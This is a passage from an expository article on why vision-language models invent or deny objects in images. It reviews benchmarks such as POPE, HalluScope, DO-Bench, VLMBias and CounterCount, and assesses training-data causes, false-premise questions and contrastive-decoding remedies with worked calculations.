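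Neuhaus and Hein think the random version of POPE has become too easy to separate good models. *DASH* (2025) offers harder questions, built from photographs in which several models had already reported an absent object. These questions can rank models, but they can't show how often models err on ordinary pictures, because the photographs were chosen for having caused errors. Researchers still use POPE, for example in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026). No CHAIR or POPE scores appear to be public for the leading commercial models of 2026, although three of them have been evaluated on a related test, described below.

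### How training data can teach the error

The training loss itself can reward invention. Suppose that 100 training photographs of set tables look alike to the image encoder, because the forks are too small or lie behind the plates, and that 70 of the reference captions mention a fork. If the model gives "fork" the probability $p$ at that point in the caption, its average loss there is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

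which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. A model that has learned this perfectly will mention a fork in 70% of such pictures, including some that have none. The calculation is the same whether the forks are hard to see or not visible at all, so captions that mention invisible things teach the model to add them.

Li and colleagues looked for signs of this in four models by comparing the objects the models invented with the objects common in MSCOCO, the source of most visual instruction data at the time. On average, roughly half of the objects invented for a picture were among the ten most common of MSCOCO's 80 kinds. In pictures with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten kinds that most often appear with dining tables. These results fit the explanation but don't prove that the image data caused the errors, since forks and tables also appear together in ordinary text,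 and the language model was trained on plenty of it.

LLaVA's instruction data, which a text-only GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions, contain more direct evidence. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) prints an example based on a photograph of people with luggage around a black car in a parking garage. One of the five human captions describes the car as "being packed for a trip", and GPT-4's detailed description likewise has three people packing their luggage into the car "for a trip". That is a sensible guess, but the photograph doesn't show where anybody is going. LLaVA trained on 158,000 examples made this way, in which the answers are supposed to sound as if the writer were looking at the picture. It therefore learned to state inferences as if it had seen them.

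Some of these examples are plainly false. *To See is to Believe* (2023) prints several incorrect question-and-answer pairs from LLaVA's data and replaces the data with new examples written by GPT-4V, which was given the pictures. It is unclear how common such errors are in LLaVA's data, but Liu (2025) estimates their frequency in a similar collection. For *Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu had GPT-4 write 400,000 examples from captions and object positions, and ten annotators judged 85% of a sample of 500 answers acceptable. If that sample is representative, a model trained on the full collection is trained on tens of thousands of bad answers.

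Instruction data can also be accurate but one-sided. In the same dissertation, Liu points out that most instruction data contain few questions to which the right answer is "no" or "that isn't in the picture", and suggests that this is one reason models tend to say "yes". When Liu added questions about nonexistent objects and wrong attributes, two models trained on the mixture became more accurate on questions whose answer was "no". LLaVA's developers report that their model said "yes" when asked whether a photographed refrigerator contained strawberry yogurt, although it contained yogurt and strawberries but no strawberry yogurt. They attribute this to a failure to relate the parts of the picture to one another, so one-sided data may not be the only cause of such answers.

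InstructBLIP's good results may reflect its training data. Li and colleagues note that it was trained on short texts from a wide range of public datasets, while most competing models were trained on long texts written by language models. Its POPE scores are better evidence of the data's effect than its low CHAIR scores, because its captions are only about eight words long and leave little room for invented objects.

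### False premises in the question

The expectation of an object can come from the user as well as from training. Somebody who asks "What color is the ball?" about a photograph of a surfing dog with no ball in it has implied that there is one. A model that answers "green" is following that false premise, even if its training alone would not have led it to report a ball.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, built a set of 20,000 questions that each contain a false premise about a photograph. They had GPT-4o-mini alter ordinary questions by replacing an object, an attribute or a relation with one that did not match the picture, and human annotators checked the results. On the 2,000 test questions, every model accepted the false premise more than 40% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 59% of cases and LLaVA-1.5 7B in 93%. For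 false objects alone, the figures were 51% and 91%. GPT-4o accepted false attributes 70% of the time and false relations 80% of the time.

These percentages depend on a language model that judged the answers without seeing the pictures. A second judge gave somewhat lower percentages, such as 84% for LLaVA-1.5. In one example, GPT-4o was asked what was behind the blue trolley in a street scene that had no blue trolley. It listed several cyclists behind it and added that there was also an orange trolley.

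Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to choose the false objects, and plausibility was not a criterion. One question about a photograph of a hummingbird concerns the fins of a fish. This suggests that a question's wording can mislead a model even when little in its training would lead it to expect the object. But the researchers did not ask whether each false object was present, so their results can't show how many of the objects a model would have reported without the misleading wording.

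Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *When Prompts Override Vision*. Their test, HalluScope, has four questions about each picture. One is about an object that is present, one about a random absent object, and one about an absent object that would fit the scene. The fourth is worded as if that last object were there. For a photograph of a baseball game, the questions were whether it contained a baseball bat (yes), a statue (no) and a baseball cap (no), and what logo was on the batter's cap.

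To find the fitting object $o$, they added up its pointwise mutual information with every object $v$ in the picture, which measures how much more often two objects occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{v\ \text{in picture}} \log\frac{P(o, v)}{P(o)\,P(v)}$$

They then took the highest-scoring object that was not in the picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 3,000 pictures. In the last column, an answer counted as correct if it rejected the false premise.

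| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Fitting absent object | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

The drop from the second column to the third is the effect of stored expectations, and the drop from the third to the fourth is the additional effect of a question that presupposes the object. LLaVA-1.5 correctly denied the fitting object in 54.6% of the pictures when asked about it directly, but rejected the false premise in only 6.3%. So in at least 48% of the pictures (at least 23% for InternVL3.5), the model answered the direct question correctly but went along with the false premise, which poor vision alone can't explain.

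The form of the question, rather than its false premise, may cause part of the second drop. "Is there a cap?" can be answered "no", while "What logo is on the cap?" calls for the name of a logo, and a model trained only on answerable questions has seen few examples of rejecting a premise. In either case, the cause lies in the text. Possible remedies include further training on questions with false premises and methods such as NoLan, which suppresses the language prior while the model generates its answer.

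Khayatan and colleagues' further conclusion that the models' vision is reliable, which they draw from the first two columns, is less convincing. They chose the present objects most strongly associated with the fitting absent object, so the present objects also fit the scene, while the random absent objects do not. A model could score well on both without looking closely, by saying yes to objects that fit the scene, like the bat, and no to those that don't, like the statue. The third column is not fully reliable either, because other AI models decided which objects were absent, and they are most likely to be wrong about objects that fit the scene. Even in POPE, which uses human labels, Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.5% of the "no" labels were wrong or debatable in the adversarial version, against 1.6% in the random one.

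### Denying what is there

A better test of vision uses objects that are present but out of place. For *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 124 everyday scenes, each with one object that did not belong. In a second version of each scene, they erased an object that did belong. They then separately varied the pressure from the text and the visibility of the object.

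Wang and colleagues varied the pressure on the model by putting a false sentence before the question. The mildest was "I suspect there is no…", followed by the name of an object that was in the picture. Stronger versions began with "I believe" and "I am certain", and a neutral version omitted the sentence. They call this sentence a contextual prior, but it is a user's assertion, so a model that agrees with it may be deferring to the user rather than relying on what it has learned about scenes. To vary how visible the object was, they asked the neutral question about the whole picture, then about a part containing the object and its neighbours, and finally about a close crop of the object.

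Many open models denied the object more often as the user's certainty grew. Under the neutral question, most models denied it less often as the crop became tighter. Wang and colleagues also tested every combination of pressure and crop on four sizes of InternVL2.5. Tighter crops reduced denials at every level of pressure, and more pressure increased them at every crop. The two effects were roughly additive for every size except the 4-billion-parameter model, which denied nearly everything once the user was "certain", whatever the crop.

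Cropping makes the object larger and removes the surroundings that made it unlikely. Both changes could help, so cropping doesn't isolate vision perfectly, and we can't tell from the experiment which change helped more.

With the erased objects, the pressure was presumably towards a false "yes" instead, and several open models did say that more absent objects were present as that pressure grew. An expectation that outweighs the picture can therefore lead a model either to invent objects or to deny ones that are there. CHAIR counts only the invented objects, so training a model to be more sceptical could lower its CHAIR score while making it worse at reporting what is there.

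Wang and colleagues sum up their results in two scores. The first is the share of out-of-place objects that a model finds in the cropped pictures under the neutral question. The second measures resistance to pressure. $A$ is the average rate of false denials over the levels of pressure and $B$ the average rate of false affirmations, with half weight for the first and last levels:

$$\text{resistance} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{A + B}{2}\right)$$

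| Model | Found in crops | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The first column favors models that tend to answer "yes", because every object in the crops is present, and this probably accounts for part of InstructBLIP's 89.1. The second column doesn't favor them. A model that always said "yes" would score 50, because it would make no false denials but would affirm every absent object, and a model that always said "no" would also score 50. InstructBLIP's 8.4 is far below that, so it must have changed its answers to agree with the prompt, both denying objects that were present and affirming objects that were absent.

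Size alone did not make models more resistant, as the two InternVL2.5 models in the table show. The three commercial models, which now have newer successors, were much steadier than the open ones. Still, across all conditions, GPT-5.2 affirmed only 80.5% of the objects that were present. It missed 12.5% even in the crops, where nobody had told it anything false, so either it failed to recognise some objects or the generated images were unclear. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 50 real photographs and saw the same trends.

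## Subtracting what the model would say without the picture

If a language prior causes a model to mention a fork that isn't in the picture, weakening the prior should make that error less likely. Researchers have tried several ways of weakening it, mostly to make models more accurate, but each attempt also tests whether the prior causes the error. The test is informative only if the remedy works by weakening the prior, and researchers disagree about whether the best-known remedies do.

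### Signs that the prior is to blame

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, asked whether invented objects come from the image encoder or the language model. They collected the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested its encoder, CLIP, on just those questions. CLIP can measure by itself how well a picture fits a caption such as "A photo of an elephant", and it got 83% of the questions right. They conclude that the encoder detects objects reliably and that the language model's prior causes most of the errors.

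The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "present" would have scored nearly as well. The reported precision and recall (83.7% and 98.3%) imply that in about 82% of these questions the object was present and LLaVA-1.5 had said it wasn't. In the rest, where LLaVA-1.5 had invented an object, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time, though a stricter threshold for "present" would change that figure. As it stands, the test shows that LLaVA-1.5 misses objects its encoder detects, but it doesn't rule out the encoder as a source of the invented ones.

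Ren and colleagues also compared the model's probabilities for its answer with and without the picture. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones. On average, then, the picture changed the probabilities less when the answer was wrong. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 13B answered that there were seven dwarfs in a picture of Snow White with six, and it gave the same answer without the picture.

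In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024), Favero, Zancato and colleagues found a similar pattern within single captions. At each word, they measured how much the picture changed the model's predictions for the next word. As the caption grew longer, the picture's influence shrank and invented objects became more frequent. They call this a fading memory of the picture.

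Both patterns have other possible explanations. Small differences could be a sign of poor vision, since a picture that the model can't make out will also change its predictions very little. Late in a caption, the earlier words already convey much of what the picture shows. Favero and colleagues give the example of "Peanut bu", which a model can complete without the picture. To find out whether the prior causes the errors, one has to change the prior.

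### Two runs and a subtraction

Contrastive decoding does this without any retraining. A model computes its next-word probabilities from scores, by exponentiating the scores and dividing by the total. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice, once with the picture and once with the picture missing or spoiled, and combines the two scores of each word:

$$\text{new score} = (1+a)\times\text{score with image} - a\times\text{score without image}$$

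The constant $a$ sets the strength of the correction. The formula multiplies the difference the picture made by $a$ and adds the result to the ordinary score. That difference is the $\Delta$ from the first section, apart from a constant that is the same for every word.

Suppose a user asks what is lying next to the fork in a photograph, and the candidate answers are "knife" and "spoon". Knives usually lie next to forks, so "knife" scores far higher without the picture. The table shows invented scores for two photographs, with $a = 1$.

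| Photograph | Word | With image | Without image | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, shows a spoon | knife | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| | spoon | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Dark, shows a knife | knife | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| | spoon | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Given the clear photograph, the model would have narrowly chosen "knife". The picture had raised the score of "spoon" by 1.2 and lowered that of "knife" by 0.2, and doubling these changes gives "spoon" the higher score. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "spoon" rises from 45% to 77%.

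The object in the dark photograph is hard to make out, so the model relies on its prior and correctly chooses "knife". The subtraction changes this answer to "spoon" as well. With $a = 1$, the choice changes whenever the favourite's lead without the picture is more than twice its lead with the picture. That happens both when the picture contradicts the prior and when it is too poor to confirm it. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, also warns that suppressing the prior can remove a useful inference when the image is ambiguous.

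For a yes/no question such as "Is there a fork in the image?", the model's scores without a picture are the same whichever photograph the user is asking about. Subtracting them therefore sets a separate threshold for each object, and the corrected answer is "yes" if the lead of "yes" over "no" with the picture is more than half what it is without the picture. The correction can make better use of what the model has already extracted from the photograph, but it doesn't add any new information about it.

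NoLan removes the picture from the second run. Its simpler version fixes $a$ at 1, and the other varies $a$ between 0.8 and 1.6, correcting most strongly where the two runs agree most. An earlier method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), covers the picture with noise instead. VCD and several of its relatives also discard any word whose probability given the unaltered picture is below a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the most probable word's. Without this rule, a word that is improbable with the picture but even more improbable without it could be chosen.

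### A correction that grows with the caption

Favero and colleagues designed their method, M3ID, to counteract the fading they had observed. The correction for the $t$-th word has the strength

$$a_t = e^{\lambda t} - 1$$

With the preferred $\lambda$ of 0.02, $a_t$ is 0.2 at the tenth word or word piece, 1.7 at the fiftieth and 6.4 at the hundredth. M3ID skips the correction wherever the most likely next word or word piece has a probability above 30%, because the correction would otherwise also penalise obvious words such as "of".

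They also used M3ID to produce material for preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. For each of 10,000 pairs, the preferred caption $y^+$ came from the model with M3ID. The rejected caption $y^-$ came from the model without the picture, after a first sentence written with it, so that the two captions were about the same scene. The loss compares the new model $p$ with the original $p_0$:

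$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(b\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - b\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred caption becomes more probable, relative to the original model, and the rejected one less so. Nobody had to label anything. The results for LLaVA 13B, a model from 2023, are now of historical interest (all figures are percentages):

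| | Invented among objects mentioned | Captions with an invented object | Present objects mentioned | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.4 | 18.5 | 55.2 | 63.8 |
| M3ID | 5.5 | 13.2 | 54.0 | 77.5 |
| M3ID and preference training | 5.3 | 12.6 | 54.2 | 79.2 |

M3ID reduced the share of invented objects by 25%, and adding preference training brought the reduction to 28%. The captions still mentioned almost as many of the objects in the picture as before. One would expect this if the prior had caused many of the inventions.

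The POPE result is harder to interpret. The original model answered "yes" to 83.7% of the questions, and M3ID reduced this to 61.8%. Together with the accuracies, these figures imply that the rate of "yes" answers fell from 70% to 34% for absent objects, but also from 97% to 89% for present ones. A general reluctance to say "yes" would also have lowered both rates.

A stronger correction made the captions worse. When Favero and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 0.1 in the 7-billion-parameter model, the captions mentioned 45.5% of the objects present instead of 55.0%, and the share of invented objects rose from 5.8% to 7.2%. They describe how the method can make the model leave out a man standing beside a dog on a leash. The leash alone makes a person likely, so the picture adds little to the score of "man", and the correction favours other words.

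### Do the gains come from the subtraction?

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that contrastive decoding raises POPE scores for reasons unrelated to hallucination. One is that it shifts answers toward "yes". This can help LLaVA-1.5, which, unlike the first LLaVA, tends to answer "no" too often. On POPE's random questions about MSCOCO photographs, VCD raised the model's share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial questions about images from another collection, GQA, VCD raised the share from an already higher 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

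This happens because the model sees a noisy picture in the second run and mostly answers "no", so subtracting those scores pushes the final answer towards "yes". Yin and colleagues then built sham remedies that could not improve a model's grounding. One changed every near-tie to "yes" and reached 89.6% on the random MSCOCO questions, a point more than VCD.

Their other explanation is that much of the apparent benefit of the subtraction could come from the rule that discards improbable words. Many papers on contrastive decoding compare it with sampling, in which the model draws a word at random according to the probabilities. Yin and colleagues describe a question about a cell phone to which LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling gets this question wrong about one time in eleven. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable answer, gets it right every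 time. Sampling with the rule does too, because the rule discards "yes" when 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%.

The same objection applies to NoLan, although Yin and colleagues didn't test it. Ren and colleagues used sampling as their baseline. Here are their results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on MSCOCO next to the ones that Yin and colleagues obtained from the same model with greedy decoding and no correction at all (percentages of correct answers):

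| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Ren and colleagues) | 83.3 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| NoLan, variable strength (Ren and colleagues) | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.8 |
| Greedy, no correction (Yin and colleagues) | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |

The last two rows are nearly identical, so NoLan seems to have gained little over greedy decoding on these questions, although the rows come from different teams and small differences in set-up could hide a real effect. This objection applies less to M3ID, because Favero and colleagues' baseline sampled at a low temperature, which makes the model choose the most probable word more often.

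In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that from the eighth of LLaVA-1.5 7B's 32 layers onwards, a simple classifier could read from the model's internal activity whether the object in question was in the picture. A remedy that targets invented objects should use this information to push false "yes" answers towards "no" more than true ones. VCD hardly did so. In pairs of one false and one true "yes", its correction favoured "no" more for the false answer than for the true one 52.3% of the time, where chance gives 50%. It moved 96.5% of the false "yes" answers further towards "yes". Adding the same fixed number to every question's score, whatever the picture, gave higher accuracy than any of the three contrastive methods they tested.

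They explain that the noise did not hide enough of the picture. The model's activity still indicated fairly well whether the object was there, and subtracting one run from the other largely cancels a signal present in both. This part of the criticism does not apply to NoLan and M3ID, which remove the picture entirely.

Captions gave VCD no better support. The next table shows the percentage of detailed descriptions with an invented object, from the same study.

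| Model | Sampling | VCD | Greedy, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.4 | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 31.2 | 28.8 | 22.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 33.5 | 33.5 | 29.4 |

When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's correction for LLaVA-1.5 with random numbers of similar size, the rate was 51.4%, lower than with the real correction. If VCD worked by removing the prior, random numbers should not have done better.

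Researchers still disagree about whether contrastive decoding reduces object hallucination. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey from August, describes it as effective. *CONCOR* (2026), published in November, agrees that the usual tests mix up several effects, and directly measures how a correction changes the gap between a true word and an invented one. It finds substantial differences between methods, so one method's failure doesn't show that the others fail.

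### Training the model to resist its prior

Retraining changes the model itself, so the results don't depend on a second run without the picture. In *PerturboLLaVA*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added misleading text to 160,000 of LLaVA-1.5's training questions. For instance, a question about the colour of a green banana might follow a statement that bananas turn yellow as they ripen. The right answer was still "green", so the model could reduce its loss only by relying on the picture. GPT-4o wrote the misleading text after seeing the picture, the question and the answer.

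The share of detailed captions with an invented object fell from 54.2% to 36.1%, although the prompts for these captions contained no misleading text. In a control that inserted random, irrelevant text instead, the share was still 52.4%, so the benefit came from text that appealed to the model's expectations, not from distraction in general.

Part of the reduction may come from caution, since the average caption shrank from 100 words to 89. Harsher versions of the training, which gave the model no warning about the misleading text, lowered the rate to 32.3% but also cut captions to 78 words and reduced scores on general tests. With the mildest version, though, captions covered slightly more of the details in human descriptions than before (46.5% against 45.8%), which caution alone would not produce.

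Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, worked on single phrases. LLaVA-1.5 13B had described a fork, a knife, a spoon and a toothpick in a picture that contained no toothpick. Preference training on whole captions would penalise the fork along with the toothpick. Their method builds pairs of captions that differ only in certain phrases, such as "white shirt" and "black dress", and compares the probabilities of the phrases:

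$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{phrase}} = -\log\frac{p(\text{correct phrase})}{p(\text{correct phrase}) + p(\text{false phrase})}$$

A second term keeps the model's other predictions close to the original. After training on 21,500 examples, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 41.4% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, but only from 47.2% to 45.4% in the 13-billion-parameter version.

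Sarkar and colleagues trained only the language model and left the encoder and connector unchanged. The language model therefore received the same input from each picture before and after training, so the improvement can't have come from a better encoder. It might have come from a weaker prior, or from the language model getting better at interpreting the visual vectors.

Feedback from a stronger model reduced invented objects far more. The PerturboLLaVA paper also tested RLAIF-V, a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose preference training used judgements from a 34-billion-parameter model. Only 18.1% of its captions contained an invented object. This was the largest improvement in the comparison, but it is the least informative about the cause, because the larger model may have passed on some of its own skill at reading pictures.

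### Correcting only some answers

The two photographs of cutlery show why a fixed correction does harm. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, tried to correct only the answers that need it. They used 300 pairs of pictures and asked the same question about both pictures in a pair. One picture was ordinary and the other was altered, such as a dog with one head and a dog with two. When a model got the altered picture wrong, it usually chose the answer it ranked highest without any picture. In most cases this was also the right answer for the ordinary picture.

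Their method scores a fixed list of answers with and without the picture, centres both sets of scores on zero, and subtracts:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{score with image} - \lambda\times\text{score without image}$$

This ranks the answers as the earlier formula does if $\lambda = a/(1+a)$, so $a = 1$ corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$. But $\lambda$ varies from question to question, and a small function predicts it from 13 features of the scores, such as the gap between the top two answers. Chen, Hu and Luo fitted the function on 70 of the pairs, using both ordinary and altered pictures so that it would learn to do little harm. A final check keeps the original answer unless the corrected scores clearly favour another.

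On the other 230 pairs, in multiple-choice form, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.3% on the altered pictures and from 96.5% to 97.0% on the ordinary ones. LLaVA-1.6-34B's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.5% on the altered pictures and fell from 91.7% to 91.3% on the ordinary ones. NoLan also raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on the altered pictures, by 4.8 points, but lowered it by 1.7 points on the ordinary ones.

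Chen, Hu and Luo then ran the control that contrastive decoding had failed in Bendre and colleagues' captioning test. They shuffled the no-picture scores among the possible answers, so that the subtraction was just as large but the scores no longer matched their answers. In another version, they used the no-picture scores from a different question. Nearly all of the improvement disappeared in both cases. The correction therefore depended on subtracting the model's no-picture scores for the question being asked, which is strong evidence that the bias in those scores was causing the errors that the correction removed.

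The evidence is weaker for yes/no questions. Chen, Hu and Luo asked models whether a picture supported one claim rather than another, then repeated the question with the claims in reverse order. When a model preferred the ordinary claim in both orders without seeing the picture, the correction helped in both. Otherwise, it helped mainly when the ordinary claim came first, and it often made LLaVA-1.6's answers worse when that claim came second. In those cases it was probably correcting for a preference for "yes" or "no", much as Yin and colleagues would have predicted.

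Subtraction barely improved Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on ordinary photographs. When Chen, Hu and Luo applied NoLan to the 9,000 questions of POPE, it corrected 299 errors and introduced 273 new ones. Their own method changed only 17 answers and made 11 of them worse. It also needs a fixed list of answers and access to the model's scores, so it can't write captions or run on a commercial model that returns only text.

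### One wrong word, several causes

Huang's review lists several explanations for the same invented object. The model may depend too little on the picture, register the right evidence in an early layer but lose it before the answer, or attend too much to particular earlier words in its own caption. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and the remedies should fail in different ways. Deleting the prior harms answers that needed it, as with the dark photograph, but restoring lost evidence should not.

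A net gain in accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations. Huang recommends instead reporting the share of wrong answers that a remedy corrects and the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On the altered pictures, Chen, Hu and Luo's method corrected 21 of Qwen3-VL-32B's 77 wrong answers (27%) and made 3 of its 153 right answers wrong (2%). The prior was therefore a decisive cause of roughly a quarter of these errors, in the sense that discounting it was enough to correct them. The true share may be larger, because the final check blocks some good corrections and about 70% of the remaining errors were still the answer for the ordinary picture. Other causes could also lead to that answer, since a model that fails to see the second head would probably report only one.

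For objects that models invent when describing ordinary photographs, no subtraction method has yet passed a test as strict as the one with shuffled scores. The best evidence for these cases is PerturboLLaVA's comparison of misleading with irrelevant text, which suggests that a model's expectations matter in captions too. But learning to resist misleading text may also teach a model to examine pictures more closely, so the experiment can't separate the effect of weaker expectations from that of better use of the picture.

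## Counting the parts of altered animals and logos

A counterfactual image is a picture of a familiar thing altered so that the usual answer is wrong, such as a dog with five legs. If a model says that a dog in an ordinary photograph has four legs, it may have counted them, or recognised a dog and remembered how many legs dogs have. On the altered picture, a model that counts correctly would answer five, while one that relies on memory would answer four. The remembered fact is true, unlike the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so a text-only model that relied on it would answer correctly.

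A pair of pictures, one ordinary and one altered, also allows a rough estimate of how often a model relies on memory. Suppose it does so in a share $r$ of cases, and otherwise counts and gets the right number with probability $c$. Then

$$A_{\text{ordinary}} = r + (1-r)\,c \qquad\qquad A_{\text{altered}} = (1-r)\,c$$

and the difference between the two accuracies is $r$. This assumes that the parts are as easy to count in the altered picture as in the ordinary one. It also leaves open why the model fell back on memory. It might never have examined the legs, or it might have tried and failed to make them out.

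### Five-legged pumas and four-striped shoes

Vo and colleagues built a test called VLMBias from 464 altered pictures, each in three sizes. Image generators made the animal and logo pictures, code drew the rest, and people threw out any picture that was poor or debatable. Many earlier tests put a misleading statement into the question, so a wrong answer could have come from the wording. VLMBias asks neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

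The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025. They scored 100% on questions about 66 unaltered pictures, which covered every subject except the patterned grids. The table shows their average results on the test itself, in per cent.

| Subject | Typical change | Correct | Expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | a fifth leg on a puma | 2.12 | 94.14 |
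| Logos | a fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | two circles that really do differ in size | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |
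| Mean | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

The mean of 17.05% overstates how well the models counted because it includes the illusions. Those questions are yes/no, so guessing gives 50%, and the illusion row mixes altered illusions with original ones. Without that row, the mean is 11.4%. GPT-5, released later, scored 30.72% on the full test, largely because it got 84.72% of the chess questions right.

The models did no better when Vo and colleagues asked about the change more directly. When shown a five-legged puma and asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", or asked similar questions about the other subjects, the models answered correctly 25.11% of the time, well below chance. In another experiment, they had to decide whether an ordinary animal and its altered version, shown side by side, had the same number of legs. They detected the difference in 11.76% of the pairs.

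Vo and colleagues showed the altered animals to 78 volunteers for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. People could see the extra legs, and those who had 2 seconds got 93.75% of the animals right. Accuracy fell to 50% among those who had 0.2 seconds, who gave the usual number 34.44% of the time, so people also fall back on memory when they get only a glimpse.

To find out what prompts the usual answer, Vo and colleagues cut the objects out of the photographs and redrew the diagrams without their familiar setting. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the share of answers giving the usual, wrong number fell by 40.58 points, to 35.12%. The context was clearly responsible for many of the usual answers, but only about half of the answers that changed from the usual one became correct. The share of other wrong answers rose from about 7% to about 27%, so many of these models could not count the parts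 even with less context to suggest a number.

When Vo and colleagues added context by writing the subject's name above the picture, for instance "Ebbinghaus illusion", accuracy fell instead, by 2.7 to 6.6 points depending on the model.

### Smaller numbers and newer models

Some VLMBias pictures require counting to large numbers, such as the 19 lines of a Go board. A model that can't count that far may guess the usual number, so its answer looks the same as if it hadn't counted. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by keeping most counts small. It contains 554 pairs of pictures of 379 subjects. An image generator produced each ordinary picture and then altered one part of it without changing the viewpoint, lighting or background. The altered pictures include a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a Starbucks logo with two crowns. The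 researchers checked every pair by hand.

The researchers tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. Each model chose from four numbers, which always included the usual count and the true one. Mean accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, with 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Google's open Gemma 4 31B scored highest on the altered pictures, with 64.6%.

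The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have given it in a third. They still gave it in about 74% of their errors when they had to supply a number themselves, so the list of options did not cause this pattern.

The models gave the usual count for only 39.1% of the altered pictures, so reliance on memory can explain at most 39.1 points of the 42.1-point drop. To explain the whole drop, by the calculation above, they would have had to rely on memory in about 42% of cases and count correctly about 85% of the time in the rest. The remaining 3 points must have another cause, perhaps that some altered pictures were harder to count.

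Difficulty contributed to the errors. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the true number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. It also varied by subject, from 20% for insects and other crawling creatures to 82% for housing, probably because spiders always have eight legs while cottages vary in their number of chimneys, so the expectation is much weaker for cottages. Accuracy on flags was 78%, compared with 9.25% in VLMBias, probably because a second red circle on the Japanese flag is far easier to notice than a missing stripe among thirteen.

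The models overlooked removed parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of the pictures with something missing and for 22–36% of those with something extra. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook and that the models fill the gap from prior knowledge. In ordinary photographs, a cat with three visible legs nearly always has a fourth behind the others, so training on such photographs with the caption "a cat" may encourage a model to fill in the fourth leg.

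The study may overstate the gap between models and people for two reasons. First, the researchers turned off reasoning, the text that many models write for themselves before answering. They later turned it on for four open models, but not for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, so the scores of these two don't show how well they do with reasoning on.

The other is the way the study measured human accuracy. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, but each answer was the majority vote of 25 people. If each person is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

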